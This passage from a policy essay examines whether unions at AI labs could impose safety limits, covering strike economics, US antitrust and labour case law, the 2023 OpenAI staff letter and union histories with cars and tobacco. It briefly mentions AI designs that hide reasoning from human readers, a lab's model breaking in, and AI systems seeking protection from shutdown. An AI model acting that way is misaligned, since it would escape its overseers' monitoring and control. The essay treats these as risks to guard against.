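The limit is harder to maintain if there is a third lab, C, whose staff have not organised and which never halts. If A and B both halt, C takes $300 million of business from each of them and still creates a risk of an accident, so each loses $550 million. If both carry on, each loses $450 million. Halting together is therefore no longer in the companies' interest, and only the strikes make them do it. A would be $425 million better off if it carried on while B halted, because it would keep its own customers and share B's with C. A strike costing A $350 million would no longer stop it,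 but one costing $600 million would.

The public still gains if A and B halt, because fewer labs are taking the risk, though the size of the gain depends on how careless C is. A and B lose more if C is close behind them. If C is six months behind, it will still be behind after a 28-day halt, but if the three are level, C could take the lead in that time. Staff can therefore defend a short halt for unfinished security work more easily than a long pause.

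### Alexander's telephone call

In a post on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander proposed matching threats of this kind. He imagines that OpenAI's leaders order staff to build a looped transformer, a design that runs its calculations through the same layers repeatedly and can do more of its reasoning without writing it out for people to read. The staff object. Sam Altman replies that if OpenAI doesn't build it, Anthropic will. OpenAI's organisers then call their counterparts at Anthropic and ask whether they would strike if Anthropic built one. If they say yes, neither company has to worry that the other will get ahead.

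A practical weakness of the proposal is that OpenAI's staff can't see what Anthropic is building. Anthropic's staff might reveal a trade secret by describing it, and OpenAI has dismissed three researchers over what it said was mishandled information. Anthropic's staff could strike without explaining the design, but their employer might guess who had organised the strike and why.

The two groups' promise to each other is also not binding. Anthropic's staff would have to give up pay to stop their own company from winning a race, and their shares might be worth more if they broke the promise. OpenAI's staff could do little in response except end their own strike. Belonging to a single national union would help, because it could call both strikes and pay both groups from the same fund.

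### Strikes without the companies' help

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Strikes restrain trade too, so Congress exempted most ordinary union activity in the Clayton Act of 1914 and the Norris-LaGuardia Act of 1932. In Hutcheson (1941) the Supreme Court held that judges should not ask whether a union's aims are wise or selfish, as long as the union acts in its own interest and does not "combine with non-labor groups".

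A union's safest course is to make the same demands of each lab separately. In *United Mine Workers of America v. Pennington* (1965), the U.S. Supreme Court confirmed that a union may decide on a uniform wage policy by itself and seek it from every employer, even if it suspects that some can't compete on those terms. A union with members at four labs could ask all four for the same working conditions in the same week.

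Coordinated strikes are less certain to be legal. An agreement between two groups of employees does not by itself involve a non-labour group, but the Norris-LaGuardia Act protects disputes about terms of employment, and a dispute over a model's design is hard to describe as one. Alexander concedes in a footnote that his example may be on the edge of legality. He thinks a court would ask whether the demand had a plausible connection to working conditions, and whether the strikes looked like a "nod-and-wink deal" between the two chief executives.

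In 1980, American dockworkers refused to handle Soviet cargo in protest at the invasion of Afghanistan. The Supreme Court ruled in 1982 that the Norris-LaGuardia Act's restrictions on injunctions applied even though the motive was political. That ruling gives lab staff some support. But in another case the same year, the Court ruled that the boycott was illegal because it hurt an American importer with whom the dockworkers had no dispute.

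The importer won because the law forbids secondary boycotts, in which a union pressures one company to stop dealing with another. So engineers at a cloud provider could not lawfully strike to make it stop renting chips to a lab that had refused a safety limit, and companies harmed by such a strike could sue the engineers' union for damages. Alexander's plan avoids this problem as long as each group strikes only against its own employer, over what that employer is doing.

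### When the companies join the deal

The companies would probably want more than parallel demands. Lab A would be much more willing to halt if its contract took effect only once Lab B had signed, or if the union promised to impose the same terms on Lab B. American law does not protect such a promise, for the reasons given in *Pennington*.

A small coal company, Phillips Brothers, claimed that the United Mine Workers and the large mine operators had agreed to drive smaller companies out of the industry. It said the union had stopped opposing machines that replaced miners and, in return for higher wages, would demand the large operators' terms from every mine, even those that could not afford them. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a union loses its exemption from antitrust law if it agrees with one set of employers to impose terms on others. The union may want the same terms everywhere, but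 it must remain free to accept different ones.

An employer also may not refuse to bargain over pay or working conditions until its competitors have signed. The Court cited an earlier case in which Newton Chevrolet had insisted that its contract wait until five competitors accepted similar terms. The National Labor Relations Board treated this as a refusal to bargain. A lab could still reject a halt to training because its competitors hadn't agreed to one, since it doesn't have to discuss a halt.

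Another problem is that a safety limit restricts the product. The Court said in *Pennington* that if the union and the operators had fixed the price of coal, they could not have claimed the exemption by arguing that higher prices would support wages. An agreement among several labs and a union about when the labs may train a model looks more like an agreement on coal prices than one on wages.

A U.S. Supreme Court case decided the same day, *Meat Cutters v. Jewel Tea*, is more favourable. Unions and grocers in Chicago had agreed that meat counters would close at six in the evening. This restricted sales, but it also determined when butchers had to work, and the Court upheld it. Staff at several labs would therefore face less legal risk from a joint rule on how many nights engineers may be on call during a training run than from a cap on what the model can do.

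Without the exemption, an agreement could still be legal. A court would consider its effect on competition, and a good motive might not save it. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society had defended by arguing that price competition led to dangerous buildings. One contributor to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cites that case as a reason not to weigh safety against lost competition when labs agree to slow down. Most of the antitrust experts quoted there opposed a formal exemption, though many wanted government guidance.

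Other lawyers are more optimistic. David Lawrence, a former policy director at the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and so help competition, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*. John Bergmayer of the campaign group Public Knowledge thinks the labs made trouble for themselves by talking about slowing down, when they could have announced joint safety protocols and let any delays in releases follow from those. Unions could likewise ask for a list of security measures rather than a slower pace.

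The companies already face legal risk. On 18 September 2026, six days after Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company). *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint alleges an illegal agreement to improve competing products more slowly and asks for triple damages. The consumers cite no leaked documents and rely on the executives' own statements, including Amodei's remark that some conversations would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one. No court appears to have ruled on the claim.

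Executives at both of Alexander's labs have publicly said they want to slow down, so a plaintiff could argue that staff who went on strike for a slowdown were carrying out their employers' plan. Organisers would need to keep their own records, choose their own demands and avoid discussing a rival's contract with management. This might be difficult at a company where senior managers and junior researchers signed the same "Pacing the Frontier" letter.

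The government has offered little help. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. The Justice Department has invited labs to discuss specific concerns. It could send them a letter saying in advance that it did not intend to challenge a particular arrangement, but this would not stop consumers from suing.

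### Contracts that reach other companies

A union might try to reach a second company through a contract with the first. A plumbers' union in Dallas tried this in 1970, when it asked Connell, a building company, to give plumbing work only to firms that had a contract with the union. The union did not represent any of Connell's employees or want to represent them. After Connell refused, the union posted one picket at a large site, about 150 workers walked off, and Connell signed under protest.

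In *Connell Construction Co., Inc. v. Plumbers & Steamfitters Local Union No. 100* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court denied this agreement the labour exemption by five votes to four. The agreement shut non-union firms out of part of the market, even if they could charge less because they worked more efficiently. The union had also promised a group of about 75 contractors that no competitor would get better terms. The Court thought this promise, which is the kind a lab might want, made the restriction worse because it sheltered those contractors from competition.

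Section 8(e) of the National Labor Relations Act separately forbids a union and an employer to agree that the employer will stop doing business with another company. If a lab promised its annotators' union to buy data only from vendors that capped exposure to violent material, the promise might well be void. Congress made exceptions for building sites and the clothing industry, so a contract like the Bangladesh Accord would more likely be valid if an American clothing brand signed it than if an AI lab did.

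The ban could also invalidate a clause that stops a lab from transferring a model to a company outside the agreement. The union's best reply would be that the clause protects its members' own work, a purpose courts have accepted as lawful in other industries. That argument is weaker if the clause is designed mainly to protect the public.

### One employer at a time, or all at once

Car workers have long faced the argument that a competitor will undercut their employer. For decades the United Auto Workers usually chose one of Detroit's three large carmakers, won a contract there by striking or threatening to, and then took its terms to the other two. This practice, called pattern bargaining, is lawful if the union decides on the pattern by itself. Each company knows from experience that its competitors will probably face the same demand.

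The first company to sign is at a disadvantage until the others follow. A carmaker might pay higher wages than its competitors for some months, but lab A in the table could lose $700 million by halting alone. The union could reduce this problem by setting the start date six months away, which would give it time to negotiate at the other labs. A fixed date should be easier to defend than a condition that competitors sign first, because it does not depend on what they sign. But six months is a long time in AI, and the union would have to win recognition or apply enough informal pressure at the other labs before then.

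Several employers can also negotiate jointly with a union if they all consent. Hollywood's studios and the East Coast ports do so, and American law protects the resulting agreements on pay and working conditions. But no American frontier lab appears to recognise a union for its researchers, so the labs have nobody to negotiate with yet.

A single union was able to reach several AI labs at once when security guards authorised a strike at AI offices. It could do so because the guards work for agencies such as Allied Universal and Securitas, which serve many technology companies, as The News International reported. The vote concerned the guards' own working conditions, and the union had members at all those labs before calling it.

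Kate Andrias, a law professor at Columbia, thinks company-by-company bargaining suits AI particularly badly. In *The tech workers building AI are scared of it, too*, she points out that American law only requires an employer to negotiate with its own employees, while engineers, cloud workers, annotators, moderators and vendors at many firms help build an AI system. In much of Western Europe, unions can bargain for a whole sector. One agreement covering all data vendors in a country would stop a client from avoiding a cap on violent footage by changing vendors there.

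Some European governments extend such agreements to employers that never signed, and France does so routinely. An extended agreement could solve the problem of lab C within one country, if C trains its models there. It would do much less about a lab that has a sales office in Paris but its chips in Texas. European competition law also exempts collective agreements because they improve working conditions, so a joint limit on model training might run into the same difficulty as in America.

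Swedish unions can also take sympathy action, which American and British law severely restrict. When mechanics struck against Tesla in October 2023 because it would not sign a collective agreement, dockworkers refused to unload its cars and postal workers stopped delivering number plates for them. Two years later Tesla still had not signed. Even where sympathy action is legal, it may fail against a large foreign employer that is prepared to lose money in a small market.

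Andrias has argued for a similar system in the United States, but *Nothing New Under the Sun*, a reply to her earlier work, argues that unions must first grow much larger at individual companies. Her own figures support this. Only 6 per cent of American private-sector workers belong to a union, and only 1.3 per cent do in professional and technical services. A government could create sectoral bargaining by law before unions were strong, but union negotiators would then have little to threaten employers with.

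### Labs beyond the unions' reach

Alexander accepts that Meta or DeepSeek, a Chinese company, could still build the looped transformer. Meta's American staff could in principle organise as OpenAI's might. A contract signed in San Francisco would not bind DeepSeek's staff, and they can't organise in the same way because China allows only unions that belong to a federation controlled by the Communist Party, and its law does not protect a right to strike.

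A limit at American labs can still be useful if Chinese developers never adopt it. A clause that keeps thieves from copying a powerful model reduces danger regardless, and it may help the lab stay ahead of anyone who would otherwise have stolen the model. Protection for staff who report faults also reduces danger whatever Chinese developers do. Foreign competition is a much stronger objection to a general slowdown, which reduces the total danger only to the extent that other developers don't fill the gap. Some researchers would also worry about which country gained the lead.

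Management may exaggerate the threat. Executives know more than their staff about how close competitors are, and they have a reason to describe every race as close. Staff could ask an outside expert to check the claim before dropping a demand because of it.

### Could a private deal become law?

Alexander's answer to the problem of other labs is that two unions could set an example. Their agreement might become an industry standard, or start a pause that the government later writes into an international deal. The pilots' limit on flying hours similarly began in a labour dispute and became federal law.

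Companies that had opposed a safety limit might lobby to extend it to their competitors once they were bound by it. When A and B have to halt while C carries on, A and B each lose $550 million. A law that made C halt too would cut their losses to $100 million each, a gain of $450 million each. Escaping the limit together would be worth only $100 million each.

They could lawfully campaign for legislation alongside their unions. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Pennington* that joint efforts to influence public officials don't break antitrust law, even if the aim is to eliminate competition. This makes a public campaign for legislation much safer legally than a private promise to impose terms on a rival. It also confirms part of Ferguson's suspicion, because a rule that protects the public may also protect established companies from newcomers.

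The law that results may be weaker than the deal. Wiblin reports in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill in 2026 under which only the commerce secretary could seek a halt to training, and only from a single court in Washington. The government would have to prove an imminent risk and show that no milder measure would work. An order would expire after 45 days unless the government proved its case again. A staff committee with the power to halt a training run based on a test score could act far sooner.

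Wiblin campaigns for stricter controls, and the bill was only a draft. But a company that accepts a strong clause under the threat of a strike can still ask Congress for a weak law, and Congress may listen to the company more than to its staff. Unions would need to keep their own clause in force while they lobbied, and to oppose any law that overrode it.

An international agreement would be even harder, because it would need the consent of governments whose researchers had not asked for one, and some way to check that those governments complied. A working contract between two labs and their staff could help negotiators work out how to check compliance. After a year of tests, halts and inspections, they would know which records an inspector needs to see and how often a false alarm stops a training run. But the contract would give the Chinese government no new reason to accept inspections.

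## Would organised workers choose safety?

Workers who gain power over an AI company will use it to set stricter safety limits only if they want such limits. The argument that they would has four premises:

1. Workers notice dangers early, often before anyone outside the company.
2. They care about those dangers, including the ones that mainly threaten other people.
3. Most of them would give up money or career prospects to reduce the danger.
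4. Their union would put this ahead of pay and jobs when it can't win everything.

In November 2023, OpenAI's staff used more leverage than the workforce of any frontier lab had before, and they used it against the board that was supposed to oversee the company.

### The letter that brought back Sam Altman

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. The board ran the non-profit that controlled the company, and its directors had a duty to the non-profit's mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity. They said Altman had not been consistently candid with them but gave no details. By the end of Monday, 747 of 770 employees (97 per cent) had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the remaining directors resigned and reinstated him, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Altman returned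 within five days of his dismissal, and two of the directors who had voted to remove him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, left the board.

The OpenAI staff's threat to move to Microsoft was strong because they had little to lose by carrying it out. According to PYMNTS, they wrote that Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, would offer all of them jobs. OpenAI could not have replaced almost its entire staff. The staff also had powerful allies, since OpenAI's investors were trying to bring Altman back, according to South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. Investors and executives would probably oppose a strike for a limit on training, so this episode is a poor basis for predicting how such a strike would go.

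Accounts differ on what the signers wanted. Many had money at stake. Investors led by Thrive Capital had offered to buy employees' shares in a deal valuing OpenAI at $86 billion. Shontell (2023) reported in *The OpenAI saga is far from over* that the offer was due to close in early December and was "as good as dead" without Altman. Shontell also understood that a venture capital firm had helped draft the letter. Employees later told Business Insider that equity worth millions was at stake and that the threat to join Microsoft was "sort of a bluff", according to DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip*. Wccftech reported that others had felt pressure to sign.

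Some signers thought they were protecting the mission. Rosie Campbell, who worked on preparing the world for superhuman AI, told a jury in 2026 that she had signed because she expected Microsoft to care even less about safety, Sarkariforms reported. Ilya Sutskever, a director who had helped remove Altman, also signed. He testified that he wanted to keep the company from being destroyed, according to *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026). The signers also had a reasonable complaint about the directors, who had accused Altman without giving them any evidence.

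The signatures don't show which motive mattered most. Only 23 people did not sign, too few to usefully compare people with many shares and people with few. The near-unanimity may itself be a sign of pressure, because a returning chief executive could easily have noticed who had not signed.

The dispute was not about a particular safety limit either. A law firm's review concluded in 2024 that the board had not removed Altman over product safety or the pace of development. Toner testified that the directors' concerns included Altman's honesty and his "resistance of board oversight", while Altman told the same jury that he was honest. But the board was the only body inside OpenAI with the formal power to overrule him for the public's sake, and the staff forced most of its members out. Altman testified that the founders didn't think AGI (AI that can do most things better than humans) "could be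 under the control of any one person".

### Do workers see the danger?

The directors knew things most signers did not. Sutskever had written them a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". In 2025 twelve former employees filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's restructuring plan. One of them, Todor Markov, declared that Altman had lied to staff about how much he knew of the company's lifelong bans on criticism, according to Fortune (2025). Some signers might have hesitated if they had heard such accusations in 2023, when they had three days to choose between a popular chief executive and directors who would not explain themselves.

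People who build AI also don't necessarily study how it could go wrong. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts. Seventy-eight per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as money, computing power and protection from being switched off. It is central to the argument that AI could escape human control.

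The first premise is therefore true of some workers and some dangers. The OpenAI employees who warned executives about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face attack saw a real danger early, but most of their colleagues may have known nothing about it. An annotator who doesn't know which company she works for can't warn anybody.

### What surveys can show

Katja Grace and colleagues ran the best-known survey of AI researchers' views on catastrophe, which went to people who had published at six leading conferences and journals in 2022. They received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15 per cent. The median respondent put the chance of human extinction or a similarly bad outcome at 5 per cent. About 35 per cent wanted AI progress over the next five years to be slower, 27 per cent preferred the current pace and 38 per cent wanted it to be faster. Seventy per cent wanted safety research to be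 given more priority.

This suggests that researchers would vote for more safety work much more readily than for a slowdown. But it is weak evidence about lab staff in 2026, because most respondents did not work at frontier labs, and they replied in 2023, well before the Hugging Face attack. The 85 per cent who did not reply may also hold different views.

A University College London team asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Existential threat was not their main answer, according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*. The two surveys are compatible, since someone who sees a 5 per cent chance of extinction may still worry more about disinformation, which is already happening. But a union has to choose its demands, and members who all worry about AI may want quite different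 limits.

Nobody appears to have published a representative survey of staff at frontier AI labs. In June 2026, AIWI, a non-profit that supports AI whistleblowers, was running an anonymous survey at six companies, but its questions were about raising concerns, not slowing development. Such research can meet resistance, and Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that an AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over a campaign that asked employees whether they supported internal whistleblowing channels.

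Journalists have filled some of the gap with interviews. In *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024), a co-author of a report commissioned by the American government called the level of concern among lab workers difficult to overstate. The New York Times account of staff urging a pause in September 2026, republished by The Irish Times, drew on a dozen employees at several companies. People who talk to reporters or government consultants about danger are probably more worried than their colleagues.

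Petitions have the same problem. A 28 July copy of the *Pacing the Frontier* list (akrolsmir, 2026) has 1,134 signatories, or about 4 per cent of staff at the main labs by the estimate already mentioned. For most staff to agree with them, about 48 per cent of those who didn't sign would have to agree too. That is possible. Nearly a quarter of the signatories withheld their names, so other sympathisers may have been too nervous to sign at all. But thezvi points out that even the signatories asked only for mechanisms that would make a slowdown possible later.

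A secret ballot would be much better evidence than a petition, because nobody could punish workers for how they voted, whereas they could be punished for signing a petition or for not signing it. Unions hold secret ballots before they strike, so organising could at least reveal what staff want, even if it differs from what the organisers want.

### What would a limit cost the people voting for it?

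Lab staff would pay for a delay partly through their shares. According to Lopatto (2026), Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI researcher who testified at the 2026 trial, held shares worth millions of dollars and had already sold more than $10 million worth.

Suppose a researcher holds shares worth $2 million, and her union is voting on a clause that would reduce their value by 5 per cent, or $100,000. American regulators value preventing one death at roughly $13 million when they assess safety rules. By that standard, the clause would have to reduce her own chance of dying by about one in 130 to be worth $100,000 to her. Few people could be confident that a single contract clause makes that much difference.

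The calculation changes if she also cares about strangers. Reducing the chance of human extinction by one in a million would save 8,000 lives on average, at $12.50 each. The third premise therefore depends heavily on the second. A researcher should vote for the clause if she believes extinction is a real possibility and gives some weight to other people's lives. Otherwise, she should probably vote against it.

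Even a selfish shareholder may want good security, because a break-in by a lab's own model could reduce the value of their shares by more than a delay would. Staff are probably most tempted to oppose a limit just before they can sell their shares, as they were at OpenAI in 2023. Those who have already sold enough to live on can be more cautious.

The result also depends on who joins AI companies and who stays. People who think nobody should build very powerful AI mostly don't apply to companies that are trying to build it. Those who join to make it safer may leave when they lose hope. Campbell said that both of OpenAI's long-term safety teams were eliminated and that about half of her own team left rather than move to another job there. Departures like these can change a vote. If 55 of 100 employees support a limit, the other 45 oppose it, and a fifth of the supporters resign in protest,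 the limit loses 44 to 45.

Annotators have much less money to lose but depend on it more. A halt to training could mean fewer tasks, and someone paid by the task has no company shares to fall back on. The workers at Sama who lost their jobs after Meta ended a contract had good reason to fear any interruption in orders. Annotators would have more reason to support rules requiring people to test models before release, because those rules would create work for them.

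### When unions defended the dangerous product

Whether a union puts public safety ahead of jobs has varied widely, even within one union. In 2007 the United Auto Workers (UAW) opposed four Senate bills to make American cars use less fuel. In the testimony *Pending Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE) Legislation*, the union's legislative director, Reuther (2007), cited a government estimate that one version of the standards would cost carmakers $114 billion in new equipment. About $85 billion of that would fall on General Motors, Ford and DaimlerChrysler, which employed most of the union's car workers. These companies were already planning cuts that could eliminate almost 90,000 jobs, and were paying more than $5 billion a year for the healthcare of about 550,000 retirees and their families.

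The union agreed that climate change was a serious danger. It wanted a national limit on emissions that would spread the cost across all industries, and help for carmakers. This policy was coherent, but it also let the union support the goal while opposing the rule that would hurt its own members most. WardsAuto's *UAW Makes Pitch for Hill-Terry CAFE Proposal* reported that the union later urged members to back a weaker fuel standard, which carmakers preferred, over a stricter proposal. Lab staff could easily take a similar position by asking for an international agreement while voting against a halt at their own company.

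The UAW changed its mind in 2009 under pressure from the Obama administration, which was then rescuing General Motors and Chrysler from bankruptcy. It then worked voluntarily with environmental groups for higher standards, according to The Detroit Bureau. By 2012 its president, Bob King, supported a target of 54.5 miles per gallon by 2025 because he thought the new technology would mean jobs for his members, Autoblog (2012) reported. The union's view of its members' interests had changed in five years, while the danger from climate change had stayed about the same.

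Tobacco companies recruited unions as allies. In 1984 their lobby group, the Tobacco Institute, formed a joint committee with the union that represented bakery, confectionery and tobacco workers. *Labor and the Tobacco Institute's Labor Management Committee in New York State* (Levenstein, Delaurier and colleagues, 2005) describes how the committee presented cigarette taxes as unfair to the poor and workplace smoking rules as an intrusion into collective bargaining. The institute also gave at least $221,500 to a national coalition of women trade unionists between 1988 and 1996. In a 1991 handbook on workplace hazards, the coalition argued that smoking restrictions would not fix bad indoor air.

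Both arguments had some merit. Cigarette taxes take a larger share of a poor smoker's income, and employers could use a smoking ban to avoid paying for better ventilation. An AI company could make similarly plausible arguments to its staff, for example by describing an outside audit as surveillance of their work.

Most unions had no tobacco jobs to protect, and few of them opposed smoking limits outright. In *Local labor unions' positions on worksite tobacco control* (2000), a telephone survey of a national random sample of local union leaders, 48 per cent of the local unions supported smoking bans or restrictions at work and only 8 per cent opposed both. By the late 1990s, most of organised labour in New York had stopped siding with the tobacco industry. Flight attendants' unions had gone further and campaigned for smoke-free aircraft. Their members breathed smoke all day at work, and airlines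 could ban smoking without selling fewer tickets.

Disagreement among members can also stop a union from taking any position. American law requires a union to represent everyone in the bargaining unit fairly. According to Hazards, some unions felt paralysed by this duty because it covered both smokers and non-smokers. A lab's union would have to represent the engineer whose bonus depends on a launch as well as the tester who wants to delay it.

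These cases suggest that unions resist public safety rules most when the rules threaten their members' jobs. Lab staff face less of this threat than car workers. A four-week halt need not lead to job losses, and a slower move to automated research could protect researchers' own jobs. Their union might therefore put a safety limit ahead of a pay rise, particularly since many members are already rich. That would be harder if investors threatened to withdraw their money.

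### Staff are not the public

Even if lab staff voted for stricter limits, critics could object that nobody elected them. A few thousand well-paid people, mostly in a handful of cities, would be deciding how quickly everyone else gets new medicines or faces new dangers. Staff might well choose looser limits than the public would. In a Pew Research Center study published in 2025, 56 per cent of American AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next twenty years, compared with 17 per cent of adults generally.

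The objection is strongest when staff want to overrule an elected government. The Trump administration has opposed a slowdown, and Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes a Treasury official: "We can't pause." Engineers who make their company cancel a lawful defence contract also replace a government's decision about national security with their own. An engineer who only declines to do the work herself claims less authority, because the government can still find someone else.

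Supporters of staff power can reply that the public did not elect executives or investors, who make most of these decisions now. Executives also have even more money at stake than their staff. The UCL researchers complain that "the loud voices of a few powerful people", some of them heads of AI companies, drown out the wide range of views among researchers, according to Tech Brew (2025). Where no law requires a limit, the choice is often between management deciding alone and deciding with some check from its employees. Legislators could still replace whatever management and staff agreed.

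This reply justifies some staff powers better than others. If staff can only delay a risky step until outsiders have examined it, the worst likely result of a mistake is lost time, though that can also harm people who need the product. If staff can remove the people responsible for oversight, as OpenAI's staff did, they may leave the public less protected. A contract would be easier to defend if it let staff call for an independent ruling but not dismiss the people who make it.

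Some workers have themselves warned against relying on employee organising alone. In 2018 Google employees campaigned against Project Dragonfly, the company's plan for a censored search engine in China. Two of them wrote in an email, quoted by Belfield, that employees organising against each new project "cannot be our only safeguard against unethical decisions".
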